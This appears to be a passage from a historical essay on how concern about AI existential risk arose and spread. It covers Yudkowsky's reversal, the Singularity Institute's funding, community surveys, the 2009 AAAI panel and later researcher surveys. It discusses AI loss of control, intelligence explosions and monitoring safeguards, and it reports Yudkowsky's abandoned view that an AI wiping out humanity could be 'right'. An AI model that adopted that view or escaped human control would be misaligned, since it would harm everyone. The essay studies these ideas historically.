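Brown also wanted more speed, but his reason was that every delay in reaching "practical immortality" meant more deaths. He had heard plenty of scary stories about superintelligence, and none came close to making sense to him. Bostrom also saw advantages in speed, even after he had begun to write about existential risk. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes his 2002 paper, in which he wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable" because it would reduce other risks. He described the dangers of superintelligence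 in the same paper, but thought we would have to face them at some point anyway.

Unlike most of the list, Yudkowsky wanted to help bring the singularity about. "The futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals," he wrote in *Re: EXTRO4* (1999), using his name for people who worked towards it. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he announced a long document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which gave 2010 as the target date and 2005 as a better one. He was prepared to fight AI regulation, to evade it if it passed, and to move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

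The plan also called for a nonprofit, and on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was the first organisation in the field of AI risk, but it began as a project to build a superintelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, its tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An old encyclopaedia entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, describes the original aim as accelerating AI. The descriptions are compatible, because the founders expected their own AI to be friendly. On their website in October 2000, they predicted that it would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

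### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2002, and described how in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he writes that in 1997 he believed he could prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any expected-value calculation and people can act as if life has a meaning. Humans had failed for thousands of years to find out what it is, so they needed a superintelligence to tell them. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would have to be right too.

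He later saw the flaw as an unnoticed assumption that any reasoning able to move an arbitrary mind to act must be what humans mean by "right". He still relied on something like this in 1999, when he wrote in another message to the list that with enough superintelligence, he and a fellow member would reach "the same truth" whatever they had believed at first.

Yudkowsky describes his first doubt, which came in 2000, in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that even if life was meaningless, some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have reason to regret it, so he set out to design a fallback morality for the machine. To do this, he had to think for the first time about how a programmer would put a morality into an AI.

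By April 2001, the Singularity Institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects, according to a notice from Yudkowsky in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. That June he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design an AI with benevolent goals, but he still wanted to develop AI as fast as possible.

Until late 2002, Yudkowsky argued that it was worth taking risks to stay ahead of more careless projects. He changed his mind when he looked back at his 1997 designs and realised what they would have done if anyone had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he then understood that even the best available project could kill everyone, because he was "not being graded on a curve". He concluded that the only safe course was to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to do it. He adds that this was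 hard to say among people trying to build general AI, who gave credit to anyone who had code or at least planned to write some.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six years later, and he says he does not trust his memory and finds his old writing too painful to reread. But other records support some of his account. His messages from 1999 confirm what he used to believe. The Institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, which fits a decision to stop in late 2002. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011) that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to solve.

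Contrarianism does not explain the reversal very well, because Yudkowsky had been just as contrarian when he wanted to hurry. A lack of opposing arguments does not explain it well either, since den Otter had told him in 1999 that he was underestimating the danger from superhuman minds, and he had brushed this aside. By his own account, his reasons for looking into the problem hardly mattered compared with working on the details and getting better at thinking about them. This supports the explanation Karnofsky later leaned toward, that the time spent on the question mattered most. Yudkowsky does credit one personal trait, perfectionism, for his refusal to ignore what looked like a tiny flaw, but people don't usually mention that trait when they explain why the community was special.

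### Max More's different conclusion

Max More helped to create the community that Yudkowsky joined, but came to nearly the opposite view of AI. He wrote a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, which he considers disastrous. In January 2026 he and Yudkowsky debated AI online with two other veterans of the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help. Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. Natasha Vita-More, another of the participants, said "we're not aligned", even though they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

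Some transhumanists saw concern about existential risk as a departure from the movement's values. A 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

If More and Yudkowsky were both contrarian, technical and unafraid of looking odd, those traits cannot explain why only one of them came to fear AI. The traits may still have made their debate possible, since both men had to take superintelligence seriously before they could disagree about it, and perhaps only unusual people did that in the 1990s. The community's make-up would then help explain why the debate happened, but not why Yudkowsky reached the view that later became famous.

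### Institutions and money

Bostrom took the concern into a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*. The institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and Hanson were the main writers from 2006 to 2009. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

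The Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where AI researchers and futurists spoke. By 2010 it described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the institute was "too small" to carry out all the necessary research, and hoped to start research programmes that others would continue.

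When Karnofsky interviewed the organisation's staff in February 2011, it had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky was the best paid, at about $80,000 a year. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some of them also got $1,500 a month. Even here, not everyone was working on AI. Two people were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts on rationality into books. The president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to sort out the literature on subjects like diet, in order to show that making sense of the world is a skill.

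The table below brings together his figures, those of Timelines Wiki, and Elon Musk's donation, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions.

| Period | Money | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Start-up costs of the Singularity Institute | Brian Atkins |
| Winter 2005–06 | Matching gift of up to $100,000 | Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal |
| 2009 | Institute receives $631,794 | Not broken down |
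| Year to February 2011 | Institute raises $500,000–700,000 and spends about $500,000 | Thiel gives $250,000 |
| 2015 | $10 million for research on the danger | Elon Musk |
| 2016 | $500,000 for MIRI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | $3.75 million for MIRI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $7.7 million for MIRI, over two years | Open Philanthropy |

Karnofsky told the Institute's staff in 2011 that he already accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that their team could do anything about it. He wanted to see patents, publications or other achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed. His later change of mind was therefore more about whether anyone better placed was dealing with the risk than about whether it existed.

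Concern about AI risk spread more widely in 2014 and 2015. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls *Superintelligence* a "curious" best-seller, given how dense it was. MIRI had by then adopted its present name, sold the Summit and turned to mathematical research. In January 2015 it helped the Future of Life Institute organise a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the risk to the attention of mainstream AI researchers. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety the same year, when few other philanthropists were involved. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to fund because the field was so new, so Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new institutions and training.

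### The links to DeepMind and OpenAI

The community's arguments also reached people who were building AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his reversal. Legg warned that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that put friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. This was close to the argument that Yudkowsky had just disowned. Legg still took the risk seriously, and the *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him as calling AI "the number one risk for this century".

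Tallinn and Thiel also put money into both DeepMind and the Singularity Institute.

Alterman ran the 2015 conference at Google's campus where Matthews first heard so much about AI. He recalls that a DeepMind co-founder asked to go on stage and advertise jobs to the effective altruists. Some of the other leaders thought placing safety-minded people inside AI companies was a good way to make AI safe. Alterman disagreed, though not very loudly. He thought many effective altruists were brilliant but poor at detecting manipulation, and would end up contributing more to AI's capabilities than to its safety. He adds that Musk and Sam Altman were busy talking at the conference, "most likely" about founding OpenAI, which they did that December, but he was not in the conversation and is guessing about its subject.

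The link complicates the idea of a separate group that warned about the risk. By 2015, some of the people who took the risk most seriously were funding, founding or joining the companies that would build the technology. Several reasoned much as Yudkowsky had in 1999, that powerful AI was coming anyway and it was better for well-meaning people to build it first.

### Founders, patrons and cheap discussion

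There are simpler explanations for why the concern lasted than the kind of people who shared it. One is that it depended on two unusually persistent individuals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about superintelligence in the 1990s and still were in 2015, and between them they started the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong. Yudkowsky's reversal also changed the Singularity Institute's purpose. Without his doubts, it might well have kept trying to build a superintelligence with the same members, the same donors and much the same temperament, so the average character of the people around him explains rather little.

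He could not have done this alone, though. Good had also persisted for decades, but he had no organisation, no patron and no group of people who would answer him by the next morning.

Yudkowsky was already thinking about patrons in March 1999, when he wrote in a message that reaching the singularity would take "time, brains, and money", and that his side lacked money most. He had asked well-off readers of the list to post what they might fund. Another member, Lyle Burkhead, answered that he had tried the same thing almost three years earlier and got no response. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires, because even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

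He was about right. Thiel gave $250,000, between 36% and 50% of what the Institute raised in the year before Karnofsky's interview. Without him, its income would have been $250,000 to $450,000, which would not have covered all its costs but would have covered its four salaries, which came to $226,000. On these rough figures, it could have survived that year without Thiel, though as an even smaller organisation with fewer fellows. Open Philanthropy's much larger grants came too late to explain how concern about AI existential risk survived its first fifteen years.

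Donors also need a reason to give. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, and became a donor when he found none. They had an incentive to tell this story to a potential funder, and Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was not an ordinary member of the public. Still, he is an example of an outsider who was persuaded after looking for the opposing case, much as Karnofsky would be a few years later.

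Online discussion probably did more than money to keep the subject alive between 1996 and 2005. Arguing by email cost almost nothing, and the arguments stayed available for newcomers. Online discussion continued to spread the subject later. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he knew the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with Vassar. This can explain how a concern survived, but not why this particular one did. The internet was open to everyone, and the Extropians used it to discuss hundreds of subjects, most of which never acquired a research institute.

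The community's make-up explains some of what these other explanations leave out. Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, and he was 20 when he helped to found the Institute. A university would not have hired him to think about superintelligence, and a government agency or an established charity would hardly have read his plan. But the Extropians argued with him as an equal, and Atkins paid him. The Extropians already believed superintelligent machines were possible, so he could move on to what goals the machines would have. They also did not mind much if outsiders found these ideas ridiculous.

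The Extropians differed from the mainstream in these ways without needing to be much like one another. Uniformity might have helped in other ways, for instance by making people trust each other enough to give money or move across the country. But the exchanges that most sharpened the arguments were between people who disagreed, such as the one in 1999 in which the member who wanted to wait on Mars warned Yudkowsky about superhuman minds.

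## Surveys of the community's members

Critics often describe the people who fear extinction from AI in demographic terms. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a stereotype, which they do not endorse, that portrays the group in part as cloistered and mostly made up of highly educated white men from fairly affluent and secular backgrounds. Surveys of the community's members support most of this description.

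LessWrong's first survey, in 2009, drew 166 people, of whom 160 were men and five were women. The 2011 survey drew 1,090, and the share of women rose from 3% to 8%. The table below compares these surveys with LessWrong's 2023 survey and a much larger one of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) gives the number of respondents to the blog's survey. The other figures for the blog's readers, and those for the American public, come from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. Its author, who also runs the LessWrong survey, warns that AI wrote much of the code for the comparison and that readers should be suspicious of it.

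| | LessWrong 2009 | LessWrong 2011 | LessWrong 2023 | Astral Codex Ten 2025 | US adults 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 558 | 5,975 | – |
| Male | 96% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 45% |
| White | 94% | 86% | 79% | 87% | 70% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Work or study in computing, including AI | – | about 37% | 56% | – | – |
| Graduate or professional degree | – | 24% | 34% | 51% | 14% |
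| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 93% | 92% | 91% | 77% | 27% |

The surveys classify Hispanic respondents in different ways, so small differences between them in the white share mean little. The 2023 figure for men is based on sex at birth, and about 6% of respondents that year were trans women. About half of LessWrong's respondents lived in the United States (55% in 2012 and 50% in 2023), and most of the rest lived in other Western countries.

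Most members were secular, but many came from religious families. In 2012, only about 5% of respondents were theists, while 59% came from families that believed in a god. More than half must therefore have left their family's religion, which is some evidence of independence, though plenty of educated young people do the same. Whether they grew up affluent is less clear, because the median income in 2012 was $35,000 but four in ten respondents were students.

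The members were very alike in sex, race and religion, but much less so in politics. In 2011, 34% called themselves liberals, 32% libertarians and 27% socialists, though hardly anyone was a conservative.

The Effective Altruism Survey of 2024 found a broadly similar group, mostly white, mostly male and left-leaning, many of whom had attended top universities. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) collected data on the demographics and personalities of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both surveys were done about ten years too late to describe the early community.

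### Autism scores

Social oddness is harder to measure than age or sex. *The autism-spectrum quotient (AQ)* (2001) introduced the nearest thing to a measure, a questionnaire about autistic traits scored from 0 to 50. In the original study, 174 randomly selected adults averaged 16.4, and 58 adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism averaged 35.8. About 80% of the autistic adults scored 32 or more, compared with 2% of the random group.

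Roko (2010), in *Aspergers Poll Results*, asked LessWrong readers to take the test. The 82 who did averaged 27, about a quarter of them scored 32 or more, and four (5%) said they had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome. Nearly half also ticked a description of severe social impairment. However, a commenter warned that people who fill in online questionnaires often misjudge what "severe" means to a clinician.

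Another commenter pointed out that Roko had advertised the poll as being about Asperger's. On a different blog, about 15% of respondents were gay when a poll was advertised as being about sexual orientation, compared with 5% when the question came at the end of an unrelated survey. LessWrong had about 8,000 visitors a day, and around 1% of them had answered Roko's poll. If 14% of the visitors with Asperger's had answered, that alone would explain the high rate of diagnoses. The commenter guessed that a representative sample would average 21.

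Roko then asked people who had seen the poll and skipped it to take it. According to *Aspergers Survey Re-results*, this brought the total to 268 respondents, of whom 28% scored 32 or more and 7.5% had a diagnosis. Roko concluded that response bias was probably not distorting the results much. The commenter replied that everyone in both rounds had chosen to open a post about Asperger's, so the second round could not rule out the most likely source of bias.

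The general LessWrong survey of 2012 largely avoided this problem by including the test among dozens of unrelated questions. The average score was 24.1, roughly halfway between the commenter's guess and Roko's result. But only 367 people, about three in ten of those who took the survey, gave a score.

So LessWrong's members probably had more autistic traits than the public. But Roko also quotes averages of 21.4 for computer scientists and 21.8 for mathematicians at Cambridge University, and 24 for winners of the British Mathematical Olympiad. The 2012 respondents averaged almost eight points more than the random group in the original study, but less than three points more than the Cambridge computer scientists. These gaps are about 1.2 and 0.4 times the standard deviation of the random group's scores.

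Some of the similarity between LessWrong and the mathematicians comes from the test itself. One of its statements is "I find numbers fascinating", so people who like mathematics will score higher even if they have no social difficulties. *The Geek Syndrome, Brains, and Gender* describes the research on autism and occupation as inconclusive, but mentions a study of almost half a million viewers of Britain's Channel 4, in which high scores were associated with being male and working in science or technology.

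### Mathematical ability and contrarianism

Respondents to LessWrong's surveys reported an average IQ of 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011 and 139 in 2012. These numbers are almost certainly too high, because most people skipped the question, and those with impressive scores are more likely to share them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* describes another online sample whose reported scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, implied an average IQ of 124, while cognitive tests indicated 110. Subtracting the same 14 points from LessWrong's 2012 average would still leave about 125.

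There is little data on contrarianism, although people often mention it. In 2023 the survey asked members how strongly they identified with various labels, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Contrarian" averaged 4.1, close to the midpoint of 4, while "rationalist" averaged 5.4. About 44% put themselves above the midpoint for "contrarian" and 32% below it. There is no comparable figure for the public, and some contrarians might well not describe themselves that way.

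"Risk-neutral" averaged only 3.1. Someone who strictly applied expected-value reasoning would be risk-neutral about lives, valuing a 1% chance of saving a hundred people as highly as saving one person for certain. But many respondents may have been thinking about their own money, and people can reasonably be cautious with their savings and still take a small chance of extinction seriously.

Members differed much more clearly from other people in their moral views. In 2011, 62% identified most with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. In a separate survey of 931 people, mainly philosophy professors and graduate students, only 24% accepted or leaned towards it. This fits the idea that members were unusually ready to count enormous but unlikely harms. They may also have learned consequentialism from the site, since 39% of the 2011 respondents had read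 about three-quarters or more of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality.

### Do the odder members worry more?

If these traits help people notice AI risk, then members who are more contrarian, mathematical or autistic should rate the risk higher than other members do. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

The closest comparisons are only loosely relevant. In 2011, respondents who thought a catastrophe was more likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100 were also more likely to believe in aliens, in man-made global warming and that their own IQ was above average. But the question covered every kind of catastrophe, and the published results do not include the strength of these correlations. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* compares AI researchers' sympathy for arguments about AI risk with their age, field, publication record and whether they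 work in a university or a company. These facts about their careers may have little to do with temperament.

The 2012 data are public, so someone could run a rough test of whether respondents who were most worried about AI had different autism scores from the rest. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100, about 13.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI. If the 367 people who gave autism scores were typical, about 50 of them chose it, which is enough to detect a fairly large difference in scores but not a small one.

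The surveys show that people with the supposedly important traits disagreed about AI. In 2011, 16.5% of respondents named unfriendly AI as the risk they feared most, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic. In 2012, AI came third, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. These figures understate concern about AI, since someone can fear a pandemic more and still take AI very seriously. But even on the website most closely associated with AI risk, five in six respondents in 2011 gave another answer or none.

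Among Astral Codex Ten's readers in 2025, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. Nearly nine in ten readers were men, about as many were white, and half had a graduate degree. These data don't show whether they were more worried than the public. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* seemed at first to show that they were less worried, but its author then noticed that the national survey had asked about AI taking people's jobs.

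Concern about AI seems more clearly linked to how involved people are. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who works with the Effective Altruism Survey's data reported that AI risk and biosecurity were the top causes among more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations, and also among about 800 people doing direct work on a cause. Involvement may make people worry about AI, or people who worry about AI may be more likely to find a job in the movement.

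### The same men, different worries

Computer science is also mostly male. Women earn about a fifth of bachelor's degrees in it in the United States, and men hold most technical jobs in the technology industry. Most computer scientists are good at mathematics, and the Cambridge scores suggest that many have more autistic traits than average. So the traits that the community shared with computer scientists can't explain why only the community worried about AI existential risk.

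LessWrong was more male than American computing and probably whiter. It was about 90% male in 2011, and only 5% of its respondents were of East or South Asian descent, while American computing employs many people from both groups. A defender of the composition claim could point to these differences, but it is hard to see why going from 80% men to 90% would help anyone notice a danger. A trait common among young men on the internet, such as a taste for science fiction, might help, but then it would make more sense to measure that trait directly.

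The autism figures raise a similar difficulty. If 2% of British adults score 32 or more, as in the original study's random group, that is about a million people, and hardly any of them have written about AI risk. Autistic traits are therefore far from enough to make someone take up the question, though they might make someone more likely to do so after meeting it in the right company.

The gap in moral views looks more promising, because consequentialism gives people a reason to care about unlikely disasters. But the survey of philosophers is a poor guide to what computer scientists believe. A better comparison would come from asking AI researchers and LessWrong members the same questions about ethics, risk and the future of machines, preferably before either group had read Yudkowsky.

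### Which came first

Nobody can now run that comparison for the people who matter most, those who discussed the risk early. LessWrong's first survey was in 2009, nine years after the Singularity Institute opened and thirteen years after Bostrom and Hanson argued about malicious machines on the Extropians' list. The median respondent was 25, and so was about 12 at the time of that argument. The average respondent had spent only 14 months in the community.

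Later members may also have been less unusual than the first ones. Libertarians made up 45% of those who gave their politics in 2009, 32% of respondents in 2011 and 25% in 2023. A reader who reanalysed the 2011 data found that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarians. If this trend extends back before 2009, the surveys understate how far the Extropians differed from the mainstream.

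The surveys also face a problem of reverse causation, because people may have joined the community out of worry about AI. Someone already anxious about superintelligence in 2009 had few other places to discuss it. If worry did lead people to join, a survey that found both unusual people and a lot of worry in the community would not show that one had produced the other.

How people found LessWrong suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In 2011, 28% of respondents had come from Overcoming Bias, 24% from other blogs, and 18% from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded wizard. By 2023 the fan fiction was the largest single source, at 28.5%. People whose main interest was AI risk seem unlikely to have arrived that way, so many members probably came for something else and encountered concerns about AI risk later. But a very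 long story about scientific reasoning will also attract readers who already enjoy that kind of thinking.

Worry about AI probably had a growing effect on who belonged to the community. The share of respondents who worked or studied in AI rose from 4% in 2011 to 16% in 2023, by which time the survey's organisers described LessWrong as "extremely heavy" in posts about AI alignment. Some readers must have gone into AI because of what they read there, and some AI workers must have come for the posts, but the surveys do not distinguish between these groups.

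Most respondents were also readers who did not work on the problem. In 2012, 46% had never posted or commented, and at least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to the Singularity Institute or to the rationality-training charity linked to it. The organiser knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had never taken the survey. An average over a thousand readers is also very weak evidence about the handful of people who worked at the Institute.

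An experiment can avoid some of these problems by controlling what people read. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, from Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 and then read essays about it. Their concern rose by only half a point on average, but many of them had probably seen the arguments before. If the readers had also first taken a test of contrarianism, the experiment could have shown whether contrarians were easier to persuade.

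## What established AI researchers said, then and later

AI researchers are a better comparison for the early community than the public is, because they had similar technical skills and most of them did not take up the worry about existential risk. If they had never come across the idea, the community's main advantage was having heard of it, but if they had considered and rejected it, the two groups must have differed in judgement or circumstances.

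### The panel of 2008–2009

The best record from the time comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scholarly society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them prominent computer scientists, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The list does not include Russell or any known member of the early community.

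The panel's members discussed the subject by email and phone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe the findings in an interim report from that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with "Pace, Concerns, Control". It reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion and attempts to set rules for the behaviour of autonomous machines. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention to nearer-term problems that people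 could act on.

Horvitz and Selman never give the reasons for that comfort. They come closest near the end, when they remark that AI scientists openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing. They associate the fears with lay people, novelists, film-makers and futurists, and the only two writers they name are Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, and Isaac Asimov. They don't mention Turing, Good or Moravec, who had all worked with computers or robots and had written about machines taking over.

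The panel agreed that more research was worth doing on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to avoid surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and a study of the forms it might take, to help show how likely each was. Much of this would now count as AI safety research, though the panel recommended it without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

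The members also considered dangers that had not yet appeared. A second subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims and then secretly acted against them. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted research to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Computer viruses already existed, so this danger was easy to imagine. The panel mostly offered reassurance about loss of control, which was much harder to imagine.

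The reassurance did not travel very well. The New York Times covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

By 2009, some of the most senior people in AI had conceived of the risk, read about it and judged it unlikely. They had completed the first of the four steps of noticing and stopped at the second. This may not have been a failure, but if it was, it was a different one from never noticing the risk. The panel was more accurate about the pace of progress in 2009 than the founders of the Singularity Institute had been in 2000, when they predicted that their own AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010.

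Outsiders may have contributed to the panel's creation. Horvitz and Selman mention a growing interest in "radical outcomes" among non-experts as part of the background to the study, and some members felt that these non-experts saw the matter as urgent. They cite Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example. So transhumanists were among the people who helped bring the question to the profession's attention, though the one named, Kurzweil, was an optimist.

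Seven of the panel's 25 members were women, compared with five of the 166 people who answered LessWrong's survey the same year. The panel's members were also older and far more senior, and they had spent their careers building AI. Any of these three differences seems more likely to have affected their opinion of AI than the share of women, though someone who thinks that uniform groups notice more could cite the latter.

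### Selman five years later

Selman recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* (hosted on the Future of Life Institute's website) that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Selman's main explanation is that machine perception had begun to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that some other system would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but no system did this well. Selman says even the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005 drove around "blind". Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, the older methods could use that information, so a single advance was likely to make many existing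 techniques more useful.

Selman adds that the field had not expected this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. The experts seem to have been comfortable in 2009 mainly because of their sense of how fast the field was moving, and that sense turned out to be a poor guide to the next five years.

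These researchers changed their minds because of laboratory results, which is a respectable reason but has an obvious drawback when the danger comes from the same results. Selman reported no consensus on what to do. He thought adding safeguards was the most promising course, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate programs to monitor it. One slide recommends "Friendly AI by design" and credits it to Russell, although the term "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's, so some of the community's vocabulary had reached the profession by then.

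Selman's recollections in the slides make the panel look slightly more concerned than it was. He recalls a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. That is fair, but it leaves out the plan to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. He also recalls the meeting as modelled on the biologists' conference of 1975, although in 2009 he and Horvitz had stressed how little the two situations had in common.

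### What researchers answered when someone asked

Surveys avoid the problem of memory because they record what people thought at the time. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). The respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of machines that could do most human jobs, and they saw about a one-in-three chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom was not a neutral pollster, and the four groups were not a random sample of the field. Still, the respondents answered before *Superintelligence* was published and only three or four years after the panel's reassurances.

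AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began a series of larger surveys in 2016. The first had 352 respondents, who had all published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The median was the same in 2023.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) report the fullest results from that 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six top venues. According to AI Impacts, they had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity, or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 people who received this version gave a median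 of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the 2008–2009 panel, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thought that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. His refusal also illustrates a second problem, that people who find the subject silly may not answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated that if 40% of respondents give extinction at least a 10% chance, but worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as unworried ones,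 the true share is only about 20%.

Grace has a good answer to the second problem. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. More importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have completed a long survey because they cared about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. Their median before the event was about 50%.

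It is less clear what people mean by 5%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median changed by a factor of about 750,000. An AI researcher who writes "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Even on that reading, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers found the risk absurd, since they seem to have thought it possible but continued their work.

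A survey from University College London fits this picture, although its organisers present it as a contradiction. It asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, with a response rate that AI Impacts puts at 4%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports "a very different story" from a fixation on existential threats. But someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation. Even on LessWrong, most respondents in 2011 feared another risk more than AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents to the London survey thought people should not develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% thought they should.

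Researchers have become more worried since then. AI Impacts headlined the results of its 2024 survey round, which had 1,580 respondents, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

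The change is most striking on the intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had specifically doubted. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

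More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they still disagreed about how severe the risks may become. But nobody involved seems to have proposed a campaign to explain that scientists are comfortable.

### Russell asks what happens next

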